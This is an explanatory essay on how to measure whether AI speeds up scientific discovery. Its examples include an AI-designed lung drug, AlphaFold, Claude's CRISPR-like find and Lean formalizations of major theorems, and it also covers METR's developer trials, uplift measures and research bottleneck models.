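AI saved time in the early development of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule. The work before trials took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. Trials began around 2021. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, described in *Redefining drug discovery*, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. The result is promising, but each group was small because the patients were divided between several doses and a placebo.

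The first patient in the Phase III trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial will follow 320 patients for a year each, so its full results can't arrive before late 2027. AI saved roughly three years at the start, and the drug has since spent about five years in human testing without reaching approval.

*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the average total length of the three trial phases for a cancer drug at 10.8 years. If the work before trials takes another four and a half years and AI cuts it to one and a half, the total falls from 15.3 years to 12.3, or by about a fifth. Even that saving is hard to see across the industry. Roland reports that development times rose in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrollment, and companies left longer gaps between them. Designing molecules faster doesn't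 shorten the trials or the gaps, though AI might eventually help with both in other ways.

As of late November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved a drug discovered by AI. The lack of approvals is weak evidence about the drugs' quality, because most of the 117 candidates entered trials too recently to have finished them. A drug discovered without AI that began testing in 2021 would probably be unapproved too.

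The count could change in March 2027, when the FDA is due to decide on zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda. In a direct comparison with an approved drug, 35% of patients who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on the other drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But it is debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib. The company Nimbus found the molecule with physics-based simulation and machine learning, for a target that was already known, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

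The number of AI-discovered drugs in Phase III depends on what counts as AI-discovered. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* lists only rentosertib, while IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) adds GB-0895, an AI-engineered antibody whose trial started in December 2025. Including this one disputed case doubles the total from one to two.

### What AlphaFold's users did next

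AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has been in use long enough for researchers to study its effects on later work. Its public database contains over 200 million predicted structures. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has called this "a billion years of PhD time done in one year" (quoted by Blekhman in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*). That figure is an output count multiplied by about five years of a student's work per structure, and it includes in full the structures that nobody will ever look at.

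A better test is whether people who use AlphaFold achieve more than similar people who don't. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, compared researchers who used AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 summary, users submitted over 40% more new experimentally determined protein structures, and those structures were more likely to differ from known ones. Papers related to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as typical work in the field to be cited in clinical articles, and they were also more likely to be cited in patents.

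The first of these results is the most convincing. An experimentally determined structure checks a prediction, so the count doesn't rise just because AlphaFold produces more predictions. AlphaFold could also plausibly increase the count, because crystallographers can use a predicted shape as a starting point for interpreting X-ray data. But the comparison has the same selection problem as Hao and colleagues' study, since well-equipped laboratories may be quicker to adopt AlphaFold. It would help to check whether laboratories as a whole now submit structures faster than expected from the earlier trend.

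Citations in clinical articles are closer to patients but harder to interpret. They are rare, so even a doubling may be a small absolute increase. If 2% of ordinary papers received one and 4% of AlphaFold papers did, 96% of the AlphaFold papers would still have none. A citation also shows only that the clinical article mentioned the work, perhaps in its introduction. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to turn AlphaFold into medicines, had not given a drug to a human by November 2026, according to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*.

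AlphaFold has therefore probably helped its users do more experimental work, and that work may be reaching medicine more often. Five years after its release, its effect on the number of treatments is still unknown.

### When a finding becomes a discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October, as CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

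Whether this counts as a validated discovery depends on which claim is being validated. Other biologists can check fairly quickly that the genes are in the databases and that no publication describes them. To learn what the enzymes do, researchers have to produce and test them in a laboratory, then find out what they do inside a living cell. By the explanatory standard, there is no discovery until that work succeeds. This system would therefore be included in a count of newly found gene systems in September, but might never be included in a count of explained ones.

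Its novelty is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

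The answer affects both who gets the credit and how well the result is confirmed. If the two teams found the system independently, each has partly confirmed the other's result, but the agreement confirms much less if the Copenhagen work somehow guided the agents. Either way, AI may have brought the result forward only a little, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Here the gain would be the time Copenhagen would have taken to publish. The 21 hours measure how long the search took, not how much sooner biologists got the result.

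Practical use of its results will eventually show whether the system matters, but that could take decades. In 1987, researchers in Japan reported the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR, without knowing what they were for. Experiments showed in 2007 that CRISPR helps bacteria resist viruses, and in 2012 researchers turned it into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. A count of approved treatments would therefore have missed CRISPR for 36 years. Counting unexplained DNA sequences would have included it from the start, but wouldn't have distinguished it from sequences that never proved useful.

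## Time to a result and the value of the work

Time to a result is the calendar time from posing a question to having an accepted answer, including every delay. It differs from time on a task, such as the 21 hours that Claude agents spent searching DNA databases. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, but two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Wiles needed about a year to close the gap and published the proof in May 1995, so acceptance alone took almost two years.

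AI can save a lot of working time without bringing the result much closer. If a project takes 20 days of work and 80 days of waiting for samples, reviewers and approvals, halving the work brings the result forward by only 10 of the 100 days. The gain was also limited for the lung drug rentosertib, whose trials have already lasted longer than the time AI saved before they began. Working time per task can even fall while the time to a result rises. A programmer who runs three AI agents at once might take two hours to finish a task that used to take one, but finish three tasks in those two hours.

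The average time to a result can also be misleading. Suppose a field solves 10 problems a year, each of which has been open for 5 years. AI then helps it solve 10 more a year, each open for 45 years. The average age of a solved problem rises from 5 years to 25, so research seems to have slowed down even though the field now solves twice as many problems a year. A better measure would be the share of questions posed in a given year that have answers two years later.

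### Two proofs of known theorems

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems. The people involved occasionally suggested priorities but, according to Anthropic, wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London already had a £1 million grant to spend five years formalizing the same theorem, which means rewriting its proof so that a computer can check it. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but the two projects differ in scope. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that the grant required only a reduction of the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Claude proved more. But Buzzard also promised to add number theory to Mathlib, Lean's community library,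 and to write a guide that helps people explore the modern proof, neither of which Claude's agents did.

The 11-day figure also depends on the start and end points chosen. It seems to cover only the final run, although some of the code came from earlier attempts in which the agents lost track of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that a group at Columbia University built to coordinate such work. When Buzzard tried to check the finished code, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him access to a much larger one. The announcement came on September 4, two or three weeks after the agents finished.

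In October, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and ended up with 43.1 million lines of Lean.

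This is very fast, even for 2026. A team of 15 people had previously spent six years formalizing one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reported on September 3 that a group led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize that theorem and three related ones in about seven months. A member of the group said then that formalizing the full classification was still very far off, but Axiom announced its formalization less than eight weeks later.

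It is less clear whether anyone has fully accepted Axiom's result. Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 5,600 lines of mostly AI-generated definitions determine what the final statement means, and that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right, because if one left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would presumably reject any proof. But if a definition was too loose and let in extra groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean wouldn't detect the error. The 24 days were therefore the time to a verified proof, but the result may not yet have been accepted by mid-November.

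Both projects are weak evidence about open-ended discovery because the agents knew that the theorems were true and had published proofs to follow. Suppose a problem has ten plausible lines of attack, each of which takes 11 days to work through, and only one succeeds. Agents who know which one to use need 11 days, while agents who try them in random order need about 60 days on average. If none of the ten worked, they would never finish. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and mathematicians had done that for these theorems long ago. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is much better evidence about discovery because nobody had a proof to copy, though the question was already famous.

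A known target also limits the value of the answer. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, and wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that when a theorem isn't in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people use it for further mathematics. They think the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". Mathlib can't currently absorb the code. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the library doesn't accept AI reviews and already has around 3,000 open submissions.

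The classification project added more to knowledge. It found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record and produced one new result in group theory. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe an issue in a published argument for one important step. They avoided the issue by taking another route. Both projects are good evidence that AI can check mathematics quickly. Wiles's readers needed months to find a gap that a computer might now expose in days, so faster formalization could shorten the last stage of work on many new results.

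### METR's trials of software developers

Outside mathematics, the best-known measurements of time saved come from METR's trials of programmers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Together, the developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after another programmer had reviewed the code.

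The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting average reductions of 39% and 38%.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one task into several. Counting output would have given the opposite answer, since the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on tasks with AI. If those tasks also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more code per hour actually worked while getting less done.

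Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and old, and the AI often lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The result did not imply that AI would slow down a beginner or someone starting a new project, and the team warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers. The 19% figure is now dated because it describes a few models from early 2025. The more lasting finding is that experienced developers misjudged the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

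METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

These estimates are probably too low. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more developers refused to take part than before because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

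If a developer withholds even one task that AI would greatly speed up, a trial can miss most of the effect. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, or by 52%. If the developer doesn't submit the long task, the measured saving is only 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers are probably the ones who gain the most from AI.

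METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems, because nobody could hold back a task or had to work without AI. METR gave everyone the same task, making a script for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot covers a single task, and it compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much either would help someone who had no AI.

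### Three kinds of uplift

Even a perfect measurement of time saved leaves open how much more valuable a person's work has become, because people change what they do when some tasks get cheaper. In May 2026, METR distinguished three ways to measure the gain, which it calls uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the tasks a person did before AI would take without AI than with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person does now, and is also called speed uplift. Value uplift is how many times more valuable the person's total work is with AI than without it. Under some assumptions,

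uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Before AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each a day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now completes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

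The old tasks used to take 8 hours and would now take 6, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 50%. METR assumes that the value of a day's work equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so a day with plenty of both is worth more than a day with only one of them. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or by about 41%.

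In a second example, a pull request takes five hours before AI and one hour after. The engineer again divides the day equally, and the three measures differ much more than in the first example.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per pull request, before and after | 1 → ½ | 5 → 1 |
| Documents per day, before and after | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Pull requests per day, before and after | 4 → 8 | 0.8 → 4 |
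| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value uplift | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Time savings become a less reliable measure of value as the relative time needed for different tasks changes more. In the second example, someone who asked how long the engineer's present work would take without AI would conclude that productivity had tripled, although the value of the work had a little more than doubled.

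*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the inequality, which economists have long known as a theorem about price indices. The first half holds because the engineer could do more of the old mix of work. In the first example, the old mix takes 6 hours with AI, so a full day would yield 5.33 of each item and a value of 5.33. The engineer chooses the best available mix, so the actual value must be at least 5.33, and it is 5.66.

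The reverse comparison gives an upper limit. Without AI, the new mix would take 12 hours, so only two-thirds of it would fit into a day, worth about 3.77 (two-thirds of 5.66). The engineer could have worked that way before AI but chose a mix worth 4, so two-thirds of the new mix can be worth at most 4. The full mix can then be worth at most 6, which means the value can have risen by no more than 50%.

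The proof assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that they know how much time AI saves on each task. It also assumes that AI doesn't make any task slower and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the order can change.

METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt that people know how much time AI saves them. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and spends seven of the eight hours on pull requests. The day yields two documents and seven pull requests. Both measures of time show uplift, 33% on old tasks and 12.5% on new tasks, but the value of the work falls by 6%, from 4 to √14 ≈ 3.74. People can also choose tasks for reasons other than today's value, such as learning to use the tools.

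The assumption about doubling is doubtful for research, where a second paper on a topic is often worth less than the first. If value in the original example grew only as the fourth root of documents times pull requests, it would rise by 19%, less than the uplift on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill avoid this problem with another definition, which measures how much longer the person would need without AI to produce equally valuable work. In this case, the person would still need 41% longer.

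### Work done only because AI made it cheap

The gap between speed and value is widest for what METR calls Cadillac tasks, things a person would never have done without AI because they took too long. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when Claude became able to produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken months, so the time saving was enormous. But he had built hardly any apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth months of his time and that his productivity had improved only modestly.

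A few hours of work that AI greatly speeds up can produce a large estimated speedup while adding little value. METR imagines an academic who spends 10% of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI does nothing for the other 90%, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it. In a 40-hour week, the website takes four hours. If those hours are worth as much as five hours of the academic's usual research, the value of the week rises by 2.5%.

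The Fermat proof may belong in this category too. The speed-up is enormous compared with a five-year grant, but Avigad and colleagues expect hardly anyone to use the code. The same may be true of papers that researchers write only because AI has made writing faster.

A task that people used to skip may still be valuable. Skipping it shows only that it seemed worth less to them than the time it would have taken. Scientists would skip a ten-year project that was worth nine years of their time, but AI that did it in a week would create a great deal of value. People may also have skipped a valuable task because they didn't realize its worth, or because others would have received most of the benefit.

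### Asking people how much AI helps

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent working without AI an employer would need to replace them. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

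The inequality predicts this order if respondents based their speed answers on the tasks they do now. METR had expected an even larger gap, because it thought many people would be doing things like making websites. One of the value questions also asked about other years, and the median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

These figures come from a convenience sample. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent, since two of the value questions should have given about the same result but didn't.

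A larger sample wouldn't help if people can't tell how much AI affects their work. In the early-2025 trial, developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce the survey's value estimates from 1.4–2 to 0.9–1.3, removing most or all of the reported gain. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people using much better tools. METR's own employees, who know about that trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though it may also have made them too cautious.

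METR then examined the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more because they described AI agents doing things that seemed beyond the agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. It didn't have enough information to judge the other two. Seven extreme answers out of 349 hardly affect the median, but nobody has checked the ordinary answers in the same way.

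Some AI companies survey their own staff about speed, and METR recommends that AI companies also ask about value and put the question to managers. That would be an improvement, but it still wouldn't measure discovery. The survey defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". A laboratory might highly value quicker grant reports or a better website, neither of which adds to knowledge.

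## Why output can grow faster than discovery

The number of papers was growing faster than the number of discoveries long before scientists had AI to help write them. In *Could AI slow science?*, an essay from July 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "production-progress paradox". They use "production" for papers, whose yearly number rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and "progress" for breakthroughs in understanding, such as plate tectonics. Geologists once thought mountains formed as the Earth cooled, and no number of papers about cooling would have taught them that continents move. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress has been constant or even slowing. They say AI companies and funders who try to speed up production are like planners who add lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

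The evidence that progress has lagged behind the number of papers is better than the evidence that it has slowed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that progress has clearly fallen relative to money and people, but that the trend in total progress is less clear. They rely partly on the disputed disruption index and on Collison and Nielsen's survey of Nobel-winning work. They also cite Matt Clancy's finding that 90% of the work honored by Nobel Prizes around 1970 was less than 20 years old, compared with 50% around 2015. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that there are now more of them than the prizes can honor. If a field makes two prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee can honor only one, the backlog grows every year and the winning work gets older.

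Whether AI will close the gap or widen it depends on what causes it.

### Harder ideas

Researchers may simply have made the easy discoveries first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it also reflects spending on equipment.

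Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time they wrote, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. They found the same pattern in agriculture, where they measured the growth of crop yields, and in medicine, where they measured life expectancy.

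AI can offset this decline by increasing the effective number of researchers, but a single improvement offsets it only temporarily. An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is 6.6% a year. At that rate, a tool that made every chip researcher twice as effective would make up for about 11 years of rising difficulty. If the tool arrived gradually over those 11 years, the researchers could run twice as many experiments by the end without chips improving any faster than before.

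The size of the decline in research productivity depends on what counts as constant progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of steady exponential growth as the benchmark. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for 40 years, the last doubling adds about half a million times as many transistors as the first. Even if the number of researchers grows 18-fold over that period, the last doubling still adds about 29,000 times as many transistors per researcher as the first. Bloom and colleagues' measure is reasonable if users care about percentage improvements, but it doesn't show that researchers today have fewer or worse ideas.

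In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the conclusion more directly. They followed the patents of all US firms over about 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labor productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The productivity growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

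We would also expect rising patents and disappointing growth if firms had started patenting smaller ideas, as the semiconductor firms that built up patent portfolios for bargaining may have done. An earlier version of Fort and colleagues' paper found little evidence of a long-run decline in high-quality patenting, which counts against this explanation. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI that helps firms have more ideas may do little for growth, because a shortage of ideas wasn't holding it back.

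Narayanan and Kapoor don't think ideas getting harder to find explains much either. New fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up, and each has its own easy discoveries. But if ideas do get harder to find, it isn't paradoxical for progress to stay steady while effort rises. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* points out that people also get better at finding ideas and put more resources into the search, so growth depends on whether these gains offset the added difficulty. Research effort on chips rose to 18 times its 1971 level while the growth rate stayed about the same. Had effort stayed at the 1971 level, the growth rate would presumably have fallen.

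### Bottlenecks

AI can also speed up one part of a project enormously without speeding up the rest. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous. The project now takes 1 − s years, so the laboratory can finish

1 ÷ (1 − s)

projects in the time that one used to take. If s is a half, the limit is 2, however good the AI is. If s is 90%, the limit is 10. When AI makes that share of the work k times as fast instead of instantaneous, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k), so doing half the work ten times as fast gives 1.8. A count of the automated step has no such limit. A laboratory that can analyze data instantly could produce a thousand analyses for every experiment it runs.

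The formula assumes that the laboratory keeps spending the same amount on the remaining work. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets the laboratory move the money saved by AI to that work. Suppose machines account for a third of a project's time and a third of its cost, and AI makes their part instantaneous and free. The project then takes two-thirds as long, a speed-up of 1.5. Moving the saved money to the remaining work raises the budget for that work by half. If this makes the remaining work 1.5 times as fast, the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

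AI may also take over tasks that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to that case, assuming that AI does all its tasks instantly and for free.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up without moving money | Speed-up after moving money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 225 |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. In this model, even infinitely good AI can't speed up research tenfold unless it takes over about half of what people now do.

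The starting share of a third comes from American and OECD figures, which put labor at about two-thirds of research spending. But the other third includes buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes, which smarter software doesn't replace. If AI can do only half of the non-labor tasks, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44. Jones calculates that if growth in economic productivity rose by even this smaller proportion, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years.

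These limits also depend on how much a slow task holds up the others. In Jones's main example, the times for all the tasks add up, as they did in the one-year project. An earlier study that Jones cites estimated the strength of bottlenecks in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and its median estimate was close to this example. But the study compared teams with different people, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved by anything like that factor.

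The model can underestimate the gain because it keeps the list of tasks fixed. If a simulation becomes good enough to replace an experiment, the experiment stops being a bottleneck. The model can also overestimate the gain, because money doesn't speed up every task. Rentosertib's Phase III trial, for example, has to follow each patient for a year, however many doctors the company hires. The figures also describe only the initial jump. Jones expects the gain to shrink over time in fields where each advance makes the next one harder.

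### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers leave records of nearly every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They looked at three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

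| What one counts | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every stage from writing code to releasing it. This was already true of autocomplete, which raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%.

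Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, and above 1, enough code can largely make up for missing effort. An elasticity of 0.25 implies stronger bottlenecks than those in Jones's main example and would lower Jones's limit from 2.25 to about 1.7.

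Counting releases could understate progress, because the figures imply about 13 times as much code per release, and some of that code may make the programs better. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of apps don't attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people need more time to find them, and the data don't show which.

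The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps because they were about to start a big project. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in earlier trends between adopters and the comparison group, and they checked their method on coding tools without AI. A sudden change of plans could still exaggerate the effects but wouldn't easily explain why they shrink steadily from one stage to the next. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, where the bottlenecks may be different.

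### Checking and attention

Research papers also need people to review them. Suppose each paper in the invented field gets three reviews of five hours each. Its 1,000 papers a year need 15,000 hours of reviewing, and 1,500 would need 22,500. If referees have no more time, they must cut each review to 3 hours and 20 minutes, leave 500 papers unreviewed or let the queue grow. Good papers then wait longer, or more bad ones get published.

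Peer review already missed many errors. Narayanan and Kapoor note that referees don't usually review a paper's code, even when most of the science is in the code, and often couldn't if they tried. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, data and code were not shared for 93% of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share them. Narayanan and Kapoor also count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors from the use of machine learning. This shows that such errors can get past referees in many fields, though the count isn't an error rate for AI-based research.

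AI could worsen this bottleneck, but it could also relieve it. Projects such as Black Spatula already use AI to look for errors in papers, and AI referees wouldn't be short of time. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such tools could help, but they think journals and funders would have to reward people for finding errors. Scientists can often leave a mistake uncorrected for years with few consequences, unlike a software company, which loses customers if it doesn't fix its bugs.

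Even correct papers need readers, and each researcher can read only so many. A researcher in the invented field who reads 200 papers a year covers 20% of the field's output when it publishes 1,000 papers, but only 13% when it publishes 1,500. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this shortage of attention keeps established work dominant in large fields. Studying 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, they found that in fields that publish many papers a year, the most-cited papers tend to stay the same, and new papers have trouble getting noticed unless they build on work that is already famous. The few new papers that become highly cited don't do so by gradually accumulating attention.

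The main weakness of this evidence is that fields grow as they age. Researchers in a young field may try many approaches until they agree on a good one, after which the field grows and they keep citing the same founding papers. The field's success would then cause both the growth and the concentrated citations, and the number of papers would not be the cause of the concentration. Chu and Evans raise this possibility and say they can't rule it out.

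A 2021 blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, calls the hypothesis very plausible but points out that CRISPR and deep learning spread quickly through large fields. Small laboratories could try these tools and see that they worked without waiting for the field's leaders to approve. A crowded literature probably hinders new theories more than new methods that anyone can test.

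AI search tools could make obscure papers easier to find. They could also keep recommending the famous ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect Google Scholar does. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest testing both how much time a literature tool saves and how it would affect what the whole field pays attention to if everyone used it.

### Narrower topics

If many scientists work on the same questions, they can publish many papers but make few separate discoveries. Hao and colleagues tested whether AI encourages this. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then repeatedly sampled AI-assisted papers and other papers, and measured the diameter of each sample. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI-assisted papers.

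They also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less often when that earlier work used AI. Papers that share a source often cite each other because their authors are following each other's progress. Some pairs that shared a source but didn't cite each other were extremely similar, which suggests that their authors were duplicating each other's work without knowing it. Two such papers add two to the output count but may contain only one discovery.

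Both figures compare AI-assisted papers with other papers, so they don't show that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics than it used to. AI-assisted papers made up only 0.75% of the sample, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad literature can't reduce the number of topics it covers. That number would fall only if scientists dropped other topics to work on the ones that suit AI. This is plausible, since Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI more in areas with plenty of data. But they can't establish that AI caused the narrowing. Their sample also leaves out mathematics and computer science, and most of it predates chatbots.

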